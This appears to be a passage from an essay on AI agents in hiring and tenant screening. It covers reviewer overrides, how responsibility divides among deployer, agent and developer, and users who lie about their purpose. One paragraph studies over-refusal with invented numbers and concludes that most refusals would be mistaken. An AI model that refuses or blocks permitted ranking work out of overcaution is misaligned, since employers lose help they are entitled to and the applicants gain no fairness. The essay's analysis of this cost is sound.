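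Reviewers also need to know what counts as an error. Gaudeul's participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI, and in interviews they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a hiring decision may have no known correct answer to compare it with, and asks whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the provider's idea of fairness. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that employers specify when a reviewer should set the AI aside, let reviewers adjust rankings, and log every override. The log would also show whether a reviewer overrides the AI only in favour of people like themselves.

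### Who should decide?

An agent shouldn't settle doubtful cases. The employer knows the job and bears the legal risk, and a court can hear both sides. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain rankings is also in effect making rules for millions of people, most of whom have no way to appeal. Some people will object on these grounds to a model judging its users at all, but the objection is less convincing in clear cases, because people who never learn of a score can't take it to court. It also doesn't apply to criteria and searches that the agent came up with, since no employer decided on those.

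A reasonable division of responsibility would be:

- The deployer chooses the purpose and decides doubtful questions of relevance. It also notifies people, handles their objections, and gathers evidence on validity and group effects.
- The agent keeps to the stated purpose, adds no personal data without asking, logs the criteria and sources it used, and declines clear cases of social scoring.
- The developer publishes what it treats as a clear case and gives deployers a way to contest a refusal.

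This division concerns conduct, not legal liability.

Users can also lie about their purpose. A landlord who has learned that "reliability" prompts a question will say he means rent. The agent can't verify this, but it can hold him to it by using only proof of income and references. His lie then gains him little unless he also persuades the agent to read the tenants' posts. His answer also stays in the record and could embarrass him if a tenant complains. Asking about purpose probably helps most with people who hadn't considered their purpose. A determined landlord can run an open-weight model on his own computer, so regulators are still needed even if agents are cautious.

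A cautious model can also deny people useful help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 ranking requests are prohibited, and a model declines 90% of those and 5% of the acceptable ones. It declines 18 prohibited requests and 49 acceptable ones, so nearly three in four refusals are mistakes. Whenever prohibited requests are rare, even a low error rate produces many wrong refusals. A small employer whose request is declined will probably go back to skimming CVs, which may be no fairer to the applicants.

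Wrongly leaving out doubtful data usually does less harm than wrongly refusing the whole task. If an agent ignored the accounts that applicants sent to the museum, the recruiter would still have a ranking of their CVs, and could get the accounts included by explaining that they were work samples.
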